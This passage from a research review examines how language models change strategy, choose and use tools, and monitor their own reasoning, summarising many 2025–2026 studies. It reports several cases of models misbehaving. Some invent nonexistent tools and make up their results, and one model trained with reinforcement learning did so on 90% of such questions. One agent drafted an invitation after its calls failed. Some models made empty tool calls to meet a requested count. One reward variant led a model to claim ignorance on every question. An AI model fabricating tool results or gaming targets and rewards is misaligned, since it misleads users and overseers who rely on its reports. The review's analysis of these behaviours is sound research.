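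Nguyen and colleagues think this happens because training examples show which path a solution took but not why. They tested the idea with chains of equations such as *m* = *n* + 12 and *k* = *m* + 3. Two chains led away from the starting variable, and only one reached the variable in the question. Models trained to work forward from the start became very confident about which chain to follow, whether or not they had picked the right one. Models trained to work backward from the question never had to choose, and they solved nearly every problem. Including a short reason for each choice in the forward solutions also prevented most of the harm.

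As Oh and Gobet noted, models seldom recover from a bad start. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that when a model's first step pointed to a wrong answer, its final answer was usually wrong. Hard problems could cause both errors, but *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested the effect of a bad start by making models continue from short, flawed openings. For one 14-billion-parameter model, the resulting accuracy gap on a set of AIME problems shrank from 19.88 to 7.81 percentage points when the model could see other attempts at the same problem. The model could therefore often recognize a better approach that it hadn't come up with.

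Models may do better to begin by working out what kind of problem they have. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) found that successful traces typically start by identifying the relevant features and constraints. Models more often started building a solution immediately, in 36% of traces on algorithmic problems and 45% on problems that required a diagnosis and a remedy.

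### Sticking with what used to work

Psychologists call the habit of persisting with a familiar method when a better one is available a "mental set". *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (Haq, Chhaya and colleagues, 2025) tested for it in GPT-4o and two Llama models, none of them reasoning models. The models got six problems with a shortcut, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, where the sevens cancel and leave 5 + 9. They also got six without one, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, where the solver has to add all three numbers and subtract 3. Either kind could come first.

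Prompting the models to reason step by step raised their accuracy or left it unchanged, but their correct solutions took three steps instead of one. Haq and colleagues see this as a mental set brought on by step-by-step reasoning. That inference is weak, because a model told to write out steps will write more of them. Seeing the longer problems first, which should create a mental set, also made no difference to the number of steps.

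Three of the twelve answers in the printed answer key are also wrong. For 14 + 5 + 3 = ? + 3, the key lists 15, but the answer is 19. A perfect solver marked with this key would score four out of six on the shortcut problems and five out of six on the longer ones. GPT-4o got the same scores with step-by-step reasoning, so it may have made no mistakes.

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) provides better evidence that models persist with a method that has stopped working. The models acted as scheduling assistants over 90 turns and had three groups of tools for finding a meeting time. Only one group worked at a time, and in most runs the working group changed without warning up to three times. A failed call returned only a failure notice. In control runs, the working group stayed the same at the later change points.

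The table shows the share of tasks each model completed in the control runs and after the working group changed to one that had never worked before. It also gives a switching score, with and without an added instruction to stay with whatever had just worked and change groups as soon as it failed. The score is the product of the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change.

| Model | Completed, no change | Completed, new group | Switching score | Score with instruction |
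|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 100% | 60% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% | 0.25 | 0.32 |

A model can complete every task and still get a low switching score. If it always calls the working group and one other, it scores only 0.25 after two changes. GPT-5.5 often hedged like this, which is sensible when tools may break without warning. Models were also instructed not to mix groups, so some of GPT-5.5's improvement came from no longer calling the extra group. But it also stopped failing to call the working group after a change to a new one, which had previously happened on 18% of turns.

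In the traces, a model can notice failure without changing strategy. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro chose one group of tools early and kept to it through every change. When its calls failed at turn 41, it wrote "All failed", took a time from another tool's output and drafted the invitation anyway. In the same situation, MiMo wrote more and named the tools that had failed, but it kept switching among tools from the two groups it already used and never tried the third.

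With the added instruction, DeepSeek tried all three groups within one turn and then used only the one that worked. It wrote about as much as before, so the instruction changed what it did after a failure rather than how long it thought. Making the failure messages more explicit barely changed the switching scores of GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek, though Ye tried this in only a few runs. All the models ran at medium effort where the setting was available, and we don't know if higher effort would have helped.

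### Success at card sorting

Step-by-step reasoning makes a large difference in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a standard test of mental flexibility. The test-taker matches cards by an unstated rule (color, shape or number) and is told only whether each match was correct. After ten correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (Hao, Alexandre and Yu, 2025) tested 30 people, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a 64-card version.

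When the models read descriptions of the cards and answered directly, they completed an average of 0.3 to 0.5 runs of ten correct matches. With step-by-step reasoning, they completed 4.6 to 5.0, compared with 4.73 for people. Claude's errors from following the previous rule fell from 15.9 to 6.3, slightly below the human average of 6.87. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because nobody can know that the rule has changed until a match fails.

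Hao and colleagues got much the same results with a disguised version of the test about alien planets, in which orbits, atmospheres and moons replaced shapes, colors and numbers, so the models hadn't simply memorized a famous test. When the models saw images of the cards and reasoned step by step, Claude still completed 4.8 runs, but GPT-4o completed only 2.5 and Gemini 2.9, partly because they sometimes misread the images.

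Writing helps here because it lets the model narrow down the rule in steps. If matching by color has just failed, the model can write that the rule must now be shape or number, choose a card that distinguishes between them, and use the result to rule one out. Without a reasoning trace, it has to work out the current rule from the whole history of cards and results before it writes its choice.

The feedback after each card is essential to this, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Ye's agents also learned whether each call had worked. The card-sorting instructions also said that the correct match depended on a rule and named the three possible rules, so the task itself was to find the right strategy. Ye's agents had to schedule meetings and weren't told that a working group of tools might stop working. With the added instruction on what to do after a failure, the two stronger models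 adapted well.

Hao and colleagues also found that the wording of the instructions affected some models' performance. When they removed a sentence ruling out combinations of features, Gemini's average fell from 4.8 completed runs to 2.6 and GPT-4o's from 4.6 to 3.5, while Claude's barely changed. Having more possible rules to consider evidently made it harder for some models to settle on a simple one. Because these were 2024 models prompted to reason, the experiment shows the benefit of having a reasoning trace but doesn't show whether making a long trace longer helps.

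### Switching too soon

Reasoning models can also change strategy too readily. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, called this "underthinking" and studied it mainly in R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba. In one trace, QwQ worked on a problem with two equations that described ellipses. It recognized the ellipses in its first 411 tokens, which could have led to the answer. It then moved through 24 more lines of thought, used about 7,270 more tokens and ended with a guess.

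On average, the models' wrong responses were 225% longer than their right ones and changed approach 418% more often. Like d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's counts of changes of approach, these figures alone don't show that switching did any harm. So Wang and colleagues looked for good ideas that the models had abandoned. They gave two other models each line of thought along with the correct answer, and counted the line as correct if either model rated it with confidence as able to lead to that answer. More than 70% of wrong responses contained at least one correct line of thought.

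This figure is probably too high. In a test of the method, the judges accepted about 18% of bad ideas. If a trace contains ten bad ideas and the judges' mistakes are independent, the chance that they accept at least one is over 85%.

The remedy provides better evidence because it changes how often models switch. Wang and colleagues lowered the scores of words such as "alternatively" during the first 600 tokens of each line of thought, making the odds of a model choosing one about 20 times lower. QwQ's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 38.3% to 44.1%. R1 used fewer than half as many switching words as before, but its accuracy rose only from 73.8% to 74.8%, which could be chance. Most of R1's switches therefore seem to have made little difference. R1's accuracy was slightly lower, at 72.4%, when it was prompted to finish every idea.

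The penalty applies whether or not an approach is working. It is like telling a student to spend at least ten minutes on each idea, which helps someone who gives up too easily but wastes time on clearly hopeless ideas. QwQ improved with this crude rule, which suggests that the model was poor at judging when to switch.

### When a trace supports a change of strategy

Writing out its reasoning helps a model change strategy when the trace contains evidence about which strategies work and the model knows the alternatives. In card sorting, each result was evidence against some of the possible rules. A half-finished approach to a mathematics problem offers much less evidence, since a good approach and a bad one can look alike for several hundred tokens. Without feedback, a model can therefore abandon a good method or persist with a bad one, and writing more tokens won't necessarily help it tell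 whether its method is good.

A reasoning trace tends to keep its first framing when all the later checks assume that framing. Multiplying again will confirm that the shirts take sixteen hours to dry, and looking harder for a trick won't show that a riddle has none. Catching these errors takes a check that doesn't depend on the chosen method, such as counting the eggs left in the basket or considering whether the sun shines for sixteen hours. A longer trace has more room for such a check, but the model still has to come up with it.

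## Does longer thinking help a model choose a tool?

Sometimes the best strategy is to stop reasoning and use a calculator, a search engine or another program. A model calls a tool by writing a request in a set format. Software runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. More thinking could help a model decide whether it needs a tool and which one to use, but it could also lead the model to do work itself that it should have left to a tool. Researchers have found both effects, though mostly in small open models.

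### When a call is worth making

Let *p* be a model's chance of success without a tool, *q* its chance with the tool, *V* the value of success and *c* the cost of the call. The model should call the tool when

(*q* − *p*)*V* > *c*

This is Russell and Wefald's rule for further thinking, applied to a tool call.

Suppose a model has a calculator, a right answer is worth 1, and each call uses time and money worth 0.02. (All figures in this example are invented.) On 37 × 46, the model might be right 99.8% of the time alone and 99.9% with the calculator, since it can still mistype the numbers. The gain is 0.001, which is less than 0.02, so it should answer alone. On the product of two nine-digit numbers, it might be right 40% of the time alone and 99% with the calculator. The gain is 0.59, so it should make the call. If a right answer were worth 100, the gain on 37 × 46 would be 0.1, and the model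 should use the calculator there too.

The user can supply *V* and *c*, and the tool's description gives some idea of *q*. But the model must estimate *p*, its own unaided ability, which is a metacognitive judgment. A model will skip useful calls if it overestimates *p* and make needless ones if it underestimates it.

A fixed rule can sometimes replace this judgment. A model that used the calculator for every multiplication would lose only about 0.02 on each easy one. The ability to assess its own limits matters more when tool calls are slow, expensive or likely to return misleading results.

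### Needless calls

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on grade-school word problems. Each model first answered every question eight times without tools. The researchers called a question simple for a model if the model answered it correctly at least half the time. They then gave each model tools and let it decide whether to use them.

The models averaged 0.93 tool calls per simple question. The group that included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 averaged 0.53 calls on simple questions and 0.58 on hard ones, so difficulty barely affected how often these models used tools. With tools, Gemini 3's accuracy rose from 11.9% to 62.9% on hard questions but fell from 98.0% to 86.5% on simple ones. Both changes may be partly due to chance, because the researchers seem to have used the same unaided answers to sort the questions and to set the baseline. A question that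 a model got right by luck would count as simple, even though the model might get it wrong on the next attempt.

Zeng and colleagues tested the decision rule more directly in a second experiment. They measured *p* by having models attempt each question 1,024 times without tools, then compared it with how often the models called tools. Under the rule, models should call tools less often as *p* rises, but the frequency stayed roughly flat. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, averaged 2.2 calls on questions where its unaided accuracy was above 90%. On questions where their unaided accuracy was below 20%, both Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no calls.

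Zeng and colleagues conclude that the models misjudge what they know. But a model could behave the same way if it judged its ability fairly well and didn't act on that judgment, as happened with several models in earlier experiments. Not calling a tool on the hardest questions also isn't always a mistake, because the tool may not help. Tools helped Qwen3-8B most where its accuracy without them was between 20% and 40%.

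Training partly explains why models make needless tool calls. A reward that depends only on the final answer doesn't penalize them. Under such a reward, the number of rounds of tool calls rose by up to 65% during training. When Zeng and colleagues also rewarded efficiency, a model with 7 billion parameters made 67% fewer rounds of calls and stayed about as accurate, so most of its calls had been unnecessary.

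Unlike these experiments, *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varied how long the models thought, using a team of Qwen3 models. One model, the orchestrator, planned the work and delegated it to helpers that could search the web, run code or read files. Turning on the orchestrator's thinking reduced the average number of tool calls per question from 2.7 to 1.1. On 60 AIME problems, calls fell to zero while accuracy rose from 20% to 55%. On questions that required facts from several documents, the team kept searching.

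This pattern matches the decision rule, and it's some of the best evidence that thinking improves tool use. But it may not show better self-knowledge, because thinking made the orchestrator better at mathematics, which raised *p* and left less for a tool to add.

Thinking can also lead to needless tool calls. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Su, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that models often reason their way to an answer and then use a tool only to confirm it. Such a call is worthwhile if the result has a good enough chance of changing the answer. But it can take a lot of compute, because the system may have to process the whole trace again after each call. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 16.7 points higher on the 2025 AIME than the version without long reasoning, using 1.8 times the compute. On simple factual questions, it scored 3.4 points lower and used 4.2 times the compute.

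### Choosing among 16,000 tools

Once a model has decided to use a tool, it has to find the right one. *ToolSearcher* (Dai, Song et al., 2026) gave models a search engine for a catalog of more than 16,000 tools, which returned five descriptions at a time. One request, for dive sites in Thailand and top-tier places to stay nearby, required one tool for diving and another for lodging.

The main score, F1, combines precision (the share of chosen tools that are correct) and recall (the share of required tools that the model chose):

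F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model picks the diving tool, a tool for Thai oil prices, and a tool for filtering rentals by accessibility. One of its three choices is correct, so precision is 1/3. It found one of the two required tools, so recall is 1/2, and F1 is 0.4.

Dai and colleagues ran three Qwen models with thinking turned off and on. F1 fell in all three when thinking was on.

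| Model | F1, off → on | Precision, off → on | Recall, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.443 → 0.392 | 0.430 → 0.408 | 0.492 → 0.400 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.461 → 0.268 | 0.466 → 0.280 | 0.490 → 0.275 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.423 → 0.388 | 0.410 → 0.411 | 0.475 → 0.400 |

Thinking hurt the 14B and 32B models mostly by lowering recall. They missed more of the tools they needed, but their choices were not much less accurate. A model that monitored its progress well would detect that part of the request still had no tool and search again.

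Dai and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning may steer the search away from the functions the request calls for when a model hasn't been trained for this task. They also trained two small models to reason before each search. These models had lower F1 than versions trained without this step, and their reasoning often just paraphrased the request.

The scoring probably undercounts good choices. For the Thailand request, the search engine returned two almost identically named lodging tools from different suppliers, but only one counted as correct. This could lower every model's score, but it wouldn't easily explain why scores fell when thinking was on.

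### Invented and skipped tools

Sometimes no available tool can do the job, and the model should say so. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do this, using 296 questions that each required a particular tool, such as what time it is in Park Forest Village. In one version, the model had no tools, and in the other it had a single irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a weather question. A model failed if it used the irrelevant tool or invented one, for example by writing a call to a clock that didn't exist and making up the time.

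With no tools available, turning on thinking raised Qwen3-8B's failure rate from 4.1% to 5.4%, a difference of only four questions, and Qwen3-32B's from 5.1% to 8.8%. With an irrelevant tool available, it raised Qwen3-8B's rate from 36.2% to 56.8% and Qwen3-32B's from 46.6% to 50.7%. Qwen3-8B's increase with the irrelevant tool is much less likely to be due to chance than its increase with no tools.

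Training had a much larger effect. Yin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to use tools, either directly or after writing out its reasoning. Before training, the model invented tools on 34.8% of the questions that came with no tools. After training, the rate was 41.4% for the version that acted directly and 90.2% for the version that reasoned first.

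Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to the reasoning step. But the version that reasoned first also learned the training task better, with a final reward of 0.45 compared with 0.28, so it may have learned more thoroughly that calling tools increases its reward. This can't be the full explanation, because training on mathematics problems with no tools also made the model invent tools more often. These results concern training a model to reason. Only the comparisons with thinking on and off test what happens when a trained model thinks more.

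Żywot and colleagues describe a case in which thinking had the opposite effect. The orchestrator was asked what a character says in an online video. With thinking off, it called a nonexistent video tool 15 times and ran out of turns. With thinking on, it identified that the tool didn't exist and found the line with one web search. This is only one example, but the findings may differ because thinking makes a model search harder for a way to finish a task. That helps when there is one, as there was here, but none of the questions in Yin and colleagues' test could be answered with the tools provided.

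The orchestrator also sometimes skipped a tool that it needed. In one case, it worked through a computation in its trace and gave a confident wrong answer, although it had correctly run code for the same problem with thinking off. In another, it treated an online document as inaccessible without trying to find it. Żywot and colleagues don't say how common such cases were. Thinking still helped overall on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that often require tools, raising the team's accuracy from 12.7% to 23.0%.

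### Calculations that need a tool

Skipping a tool is especially risky when a task has many steps and each must be exact. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, gave twelve models puzzles that required turning one ordering of items into another by swapping neighbors. A puzzle's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles at depth 10 but 34% at depth 30.

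The "deterministic horizon", the depth at which a model's unaided accuracy falls to 50%, ranged from 19 to 31 across models. On puzzles deeper than 20, the models solved 17% to 42% alone and 76% to 94% with a search program that could find the solution. In most of the remaining failures, the model misformatted its request to the program or miscopied the output, which is why *q* is below 1 even with a perfect tool.

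Guo and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which the chance of an error grows at each step. For GPT-4o, their fit puts it at 2% plus 0.1 percentage points for every step already taken, so it reaches about 4% by step 20. The chance of completing *d* steps without an error is then about

exp(−0.02*d* − 0.0005*d*²)

This gives 50% reliability at 22 steps, but 95% reliability only up to two steps. A user who needs near certainty should therefore want the model to call the program long before it reaches its horizon.

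The program beat unaided reasoning at every depth tested, so the horizon doesn't mark the point where a tool starts to help. On short puzzles, the gain may be too small to justify using the program. The experiment also measured the benefit of having the program but didn't test whether a model knows when it needs one.

Guo and colleagues say that extended reasoning causes these failures, but their main comparison varied the number of steps a puzzle required, not how long a model thought about the same puzzle. When they encouraged models to reason longer, accuracy rose by about 1 point, so extra thinking barely helped here, but there is little sign that it did harm. They ran the reasoning models only at medium effort, and the newest models they tested were from the Claude 4.5 generation.

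They also argue that the limit comes from the transformer architecture, partly because training on 5,000 ideal solutions improved accuracy by just 0.9 points. They tried this on only one model, with 8 billion parameters, so a larger model or more training might do better.

### Thinking instead of acting

A coding agent, which edits files and runs tests by itself, often has to choose between predicting what a program will do and running it. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 4,018 attempts by 19 models to fix real software problems. They describe three ways agents relied too much on their own predictions. Some kept planning but did little. Some issued several actions at once, without waiting to see whether the first, which the rest depended on, had worked. Others decided without testing that the problem was solved or couldn't be, and stopped.

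Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated each attempt for these behaviors on a scale from 0 to 10. Reasoning models scored nearly three times as high as other models, and attempts with higher scores tended to fail more often. But the behaviors may not cause the failures, since an agent that is already stuck may also plan more and give up sooner. o1 also did better overall with more thinking, fixing 29.1% of the problems at high effort for $1,400 and 21.0% at low effort for $400.

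The ratings were still useful for choosing between attempts. Cuadron and colleagues ran o1 twice at low effort and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score. This fixed 27.3% of the problems for $800, whereas picking one of the two at random should fix about 21%. So another model could detect signs of a bad attempt, even if o1 itself didn't respond to them.

### Reasoning before a call

A model can also improve a tool call by first thinking through what the tool needs to do. In an example from *PRIOR* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a model had to calculate a percentage from a chart of revenue by mobile network generation. It mistook the 4G revenue, 540, for the total and divided by it, so its code ran correctly but gave the wrong answer. Another version of the model first added up the revenue from all four generations, got 815 and calculated the right percentage.

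Hu and colleagues trained two versions of a small Qwen model that could zoom in on images and run code. The first learned from 2,000 examples, and those that used tools had at least four calls each. The second learned only from the examples with the most reasoning before each call, about a sixth of the total, repeated so that the amount of training text stayed roughly the same. After further reinforcement learning, the second version's accuracy on five sets of visual questions was 69.75%, compared with 66.24% for the first.

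Much of this gain came from the mix of examples. A random selection with a similar mix reached 68.39%, which leaves about 1.4 points for the longer reasoning. The researchers also tested the effect of the reasoning more directly. When they cut the middle of the reasoning before each call but left the rest of the examples unchanged, accuracy fell from 67.92% to 65.85%.

A second model then judged samples of the tool calls. On two sets of mathematics questions, the model trained on longer reasoning more often chose a suitable tool with the right inputs (35.5% compared with 21.5%, and 65.6% compared with 57.1%). It also made better use of the results when its code ran. But its decision to make a first call was justified less often on one set (46.9% compared with 62.5%) and more often on the other (43.8% compared with 18.2%). The training therefore improved how the model used tools, but did not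 consistently improve its decisions about when to use them.

Hu and colleagues also worked out, for an idealized form of reinforcement learning, how rewarding only correct answers changes tool use. For a given question, let *I* be the share of attempts that use a tool, *C* the accuracy of those attempts and *D* the accuracy of the others. The share changes at the rate

*I*(1 − *I*)(*C* − *D*)

Training therefore makes calls more common when they help and less common when they hurt. Here *q* − *p* plays the role of *C* − *D* on the left side of the decision rule, but there is no term for cost. Training therefore doesn't discourage calls that make no difference, which fits the needless calls that Zeng and colleagues found.

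The formula also fits what happened when Hu and colleagues used all the examples with many calls and little reasoning. Before reinforcement learning, the model was right 43% of the time with tools available and 64% without them. During reinforcement learning, its tool use fell from about half of its attempts to 5%.

Training can also teach a model to think only before some calls. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ada-RS*, trained Qwen3-8B to handle simulated online shopping requests. Their reward for an attempt was 1 if the tool call was correct and 0 if not, minus

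0.01 × *s* × (number of sentences of reasoning)

where *s* is the share of the model's attempts at that request that succeeded. Ten sentences of reasoning cost 0.09 on a request that the model gets right 90% of the time, but only 0.01 on one that it gets right 10% of the time. During training, the developers therefore supplied an estimate of difficulty that the model would later have to make itself.

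The trained model reasoned before only 6.1% of its responses and got 89.2% of tool calls right. Turning off reasoning in the original model made it much less accurate, so suppressing reasoning alone doesn't explain the trained model's accuracy. But training also included similar shopping tasks, and the model may have learned to do most of them without reasoning. To find out whether it picked the right 6% of responses to reason before, Ge and colleagues would have to compare it with a model that was trained on the same tasks but never reasoned.

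### Frontier agents

Almost all the direct comparisons of tool use with and without thinking used open Qwen models, most with 32 billion parameters or fewer. Larger closed models also make mistakes when choosing tools. Dai and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.569 for GPT-5.5 and 0.560 for Claude Opus 4.7, but they didn't compare different amounts of thinking for either model. When Zeng and colleagues gave leading models only irrelevant tools, the models didn't use them 80% of the time on average.

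*Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi et al., 2026) provides some evidence about newer agents. The researchers built software for running coding agents and used it with 38 models from seven families, including Claude, GPT and Gemini. They report that agents that reason too little explore superficially and repeat tool calls, while agents that reason too much start to assume things about the code that they could have checked. This observation comes from building and tuning the software, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison would give.

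Gupta and colleagues couldn't find one instruction that balanced thinking and acting in every model. Claude models acted more when told to make at least 50 tool calls or told that 100 was ideal. Given the same instruction, Gemini and Grok often made empty calls until they reached the number. Telling those two to use tools as much as possible worked better.

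## Can training or an outside controller supply what longer thinking lacks?

A reasoning model can contain a usable signal that its answer is wrong and still not act on it, however long it thinks. Researchers have tried to fix this either by training the model to use the signal or by having something outside the trace monitor and steer the reasoning. If training alone can teach a model to monitor and steer its own reasoning well, then next-token prediction doesn't prevent these skills, and earlier training did little to reward them. Gains that depend on a separate controller would instead show that lengthening a single trace was not enough.

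### A reward for honest confidence

A reward like R1-Zero's gives a lucky guess as much credit as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead had a model state its confidence, *q*, from 0 to 1 after each answer. They then rewarded it with

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how good a forecast was.

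If a model has a 60% chance of being right and states a confidence of 0.6, it scores 0.84 when it is right and −0.36 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.36. If it states a confidence of 1 instead, it scores 1 or −1, and the average falls to 0.20. A stated confidence of 0.6 gives the highest average score.

A model could avoid the penalty by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of 0, but its reward would be 0. With honest confidence, the average reward is the square of the chance of being right, so the most likely answer always gives the highest average reward. Under some other scoring rules, a deliberate mistake can score higher. With a logarithmic penalty, for example, a model with an even chance of being right would average about −0.19, compared with 0 for a deliberate mistake.

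Damani and colleagues trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with this reward and another with a reward for correctness alone. Both copies trained on the same questions, which required combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers had removed some of those paragraphs. Accuracy was similar, at 62.1% with the new reward and 63.0% without it, but calibration error was 0.03 with the new reward and 0.37 without it. AUROC was 0.69 compared with 0.50, which means the confidence of the model trained only on correctness was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

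On six other sets of questions, including trivia, science and mathematics, the AUROC stayed at 0.68, while the calibration error rose to 0.21. So the model's ability to spot its mistakes carried over to new tasks better than its calibration did. The comparison didn't keep the amount of computation quite equal, because the model with the new reward also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before giving its rating.

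The researchers also trained a second model of the same size to judge the answers of the model trained on correctness. This outside judge had an AUROC of 0.66 on the original task but only 0.58 on the new ones. The comparison is imperfect because the two systems were judging different answers, but it gives no sign that a separate judge is necessary.

### Predicting one's own attempts

In *Verifying Meta-Awareness via Predictive Rewards in Reasoning Models* (ICML 2026), Kim, Jang and Yang (2025) rewarded a different kind of self-assessment. As well as solving each problem, the model predicts how long its solutions will be, how often they will succeed and which concepts they will use. The training software checks these predictions against the model's attempts, so nobody has to supply extra labels.

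Training also uses the predictions to skip problems that are trivial or hopeless for the model, cut off long attempts that will probably fail, and supply hints.

The new method reached the same performance 1.28 times as fast as R1's training method. It also improved accuracy by 83% on the 2025 AIME and by an average of 13% on six sets of mathematics problems. These are presumably relative gains, so 83% could mean a rise from 10% to about 18%. Much of the gain could come from practicing on more suitable problems rather than from better self-monitoring. But people also use metacognition to choose what to practice, and here the model's own predictions guided the choice.

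### Training a model to say whether it knows

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained models on trivia questions, using two conversations for each question. In one, the model answers the question, such as which city an actor comes from. In the other, it answers only "yes" or "no" when asked whether it knows the answer. It scores 2 points for a right answer and "yes", 0 for a wrong answer and "yes", and 1 for "no", whether its answer is right or wrong.

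The ESMA method makes many copies of the model, adds small random changes to each copy's weights, and tests them all. It then shifts the original model toward the changes that scored well. In a variant that rewarded only agreement between the two responses, the model learned to answer "I don't know" to every trivia question, which made its claims of ignorance correct.

Their main measure converts two rates to positions on a bell curve and compares them: how often a model says "yes" about questions it gets right, and how often it says "yes" about questions it gets wrong. Equal rates give a score of 0. Saying "yes" about 70% of the questions it gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong gives about 1.05. The table shows the scores of three Qwen models before and after training on trivia alone.

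| Model size | Trivia, before → after | Science questions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.20 → 0.93 | 0.08 → 0.22 |
| 3 billion | 0.29 → 1.02 | 0.25 → 0.39 |
| 7 billion | 0.64 → 0.94 | 0.19 → 0.53 |

The smallest model's accuracy on trivia hardly changed, so better knowledge can't explain its gain there. R1's training method raised its score only to 0.70 and used more than four times as much computation. All three models also improved on grade-school science questions they hadn't trained on, but their scores remained low. The largest model's accuracy on these questions also rose, from 78% to 87%, which may account for some of its gain.

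Park and colleagues also tested whether models were just reacting to familiar names. They taught the smallest model facts about invented events, then trained it with ESMA on real trivia. Its score on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65.

None of these is a reasoning model, so the training improved monitoring without long traces. A method that trained only calibration improved monitoring less. It cut the smallest model's calibration error from 80% to 8% but raised its monitoring score only to 0.43.

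### Imitating metacognitive traces

Those methods train a model to judge its answers or its knowledge. In *Mirroring the Mind*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) tried instead to improve how a model steers its reasoning. They noticed that models often found the right answer and then discarded it. In one trace, a small Qwen model had to name the child of Caroline LeRoy's spouse. It identified the spouse as Daniel Webster and found his son Fletcher, but rejected Fletcher because it assumed, with no basis in the question, that the child had to be from Webster's marriage to LeRoy.

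The researchers had a larger model, GPT-OSS 120B, write traces in which the reasoner restates the goal, plans, questions its steps, corrects itself and verifies the result. Some traces were new, and others were rewrites of the small models' own attempts. When an attempt had failed, the larger model added a moment of doubt at the faulty step and redirected the reasoning. The larger model already had the correct answer, so this doubt didn't reflect real uncertainty. The researchers then trained the small models to imitate the traces, and followed this with reinforcement learning that based rewards only on answers.

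All the training questions came from one set, HotpotQA. On MuSiQue, a harder set that also requires linking several facts, the 4-billion-parameter model got 63.4% right after training on the new traces, compared with 57.7% before any of this training and 61.3% after reinforcement learning alone. Its output averaged 485 tokens, compared with 1,403 originally and 2,447 after reinforcement learning alone. On another set of linked questions, it did no better than after reinforcement learning alone. The comparison is also uneven, because the new training included a stage that reinforcement learning alone did not.

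A better-matched comparison used the same two stages but had the small model imitate GPT-OSS's ordinary traces. That model was slightly more accurate on MuSiQue, at 66.6%, but wrote 5,450 tokens on average and exceeded the length limit 285 times. So the model mainly learned to stop from the metacognitive structure. This is an improvement in control, like the drop in needless tool calls when training also rewarded efficiency. The result is weaker evidence that the model learned to notice mistakes.

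### Planning, monitoring and evaluating on request

A developer can also impose structure through the prompt, without any training. *Think²* (Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma, 2026) bases its prompts on the psychologist Ann Brown's account of how people regulate their thinking. The model first plans, then monitors its steps, then evaluates the result. The paper's main finding is a threefold increase in successful self-correction.

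That figure comes from human volunteers who compared pairs of traces by Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model. They found 24 errors in traces with the new prompt, and the model went on to correct 12 of them. With the other prompts combined, it corrected 7 of 43. Of those 43 errors, 20 came from a prompt that asked for a direct answer, and the model corrected only 1 of them. With an ordinary step-by-step prompt, it corrected 3 of 12, and the difference between that and 12 of 24 could easily be chance.

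More correction also didn't improve accuracy much. On grade-school word problems, Qwen3-8B scored 91.7% with both the new prompt and the direct one. Llama 3, which isn't a reasoning model, fell from 80.7% with the direct prompt to 69.6% with the new one. On a test of finding and correcting errors, the new prompt raised Llama's score from 52.9% to 68.1%, but ordinary step-by-step prompting raised it to 75.0%. The prompts shared a limit of 2,048 tokens, but asking for three phases encourages longer responses, so the comparisons didn't hold computation constant. The method involved no training that could carry over to new tasks, and the researchers wrote a separate version of the prompt for each task.

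They also tried using the three phases only on questions that a controller classified as hard. The controller was the same model, which read each question and answered "fast" or "slow". Llama's score on the error-correction test fell from 68.1% to 57.3%, apparently because the controller classified short questions as easy. A controller doesn't help if its own monitoring is poor.

### A small model advising a larger one

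Meta-R1, a system from Dong and colleagues, uses a separate model for each of the two levels in Nelson and Narens's framework. A distilled version of R1 with 14 or 32 billion parameters does the reasoning, and a Qwen model with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters supervises it.

Before the reasoning starts, the supervisor lists the problem's known information and goal, and rates its difficulty. The rating determines the reasoning strategy and how many steps the larger model may take. During the reasoning, software counts words such as "wait" and "assume". If they become unusually frequent, or if too long has passed since the last check, the supervisor looks for errors in the latest passage. If the supervisor finds one, the software inserts the supervisor's advice into the trace as if the larger model had written it. When the larger model reaches its step limit, the software makes it answer.

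With the 3-billion-parameter supervisor, the 14-billion-parameter reasoner's average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems rose from 84.0% to 87.0%, and it used 31% fewer tokens. The 27.3% improvement in the study's abstract is relative to a different baseline, a model trained to write less. On the AIME, that model scored 55% and Meta-R1 scored 70%. The unmodified reasoner scored 64.4%, which is fewer than two problems behind Meta-R1 on a 30-problem test.

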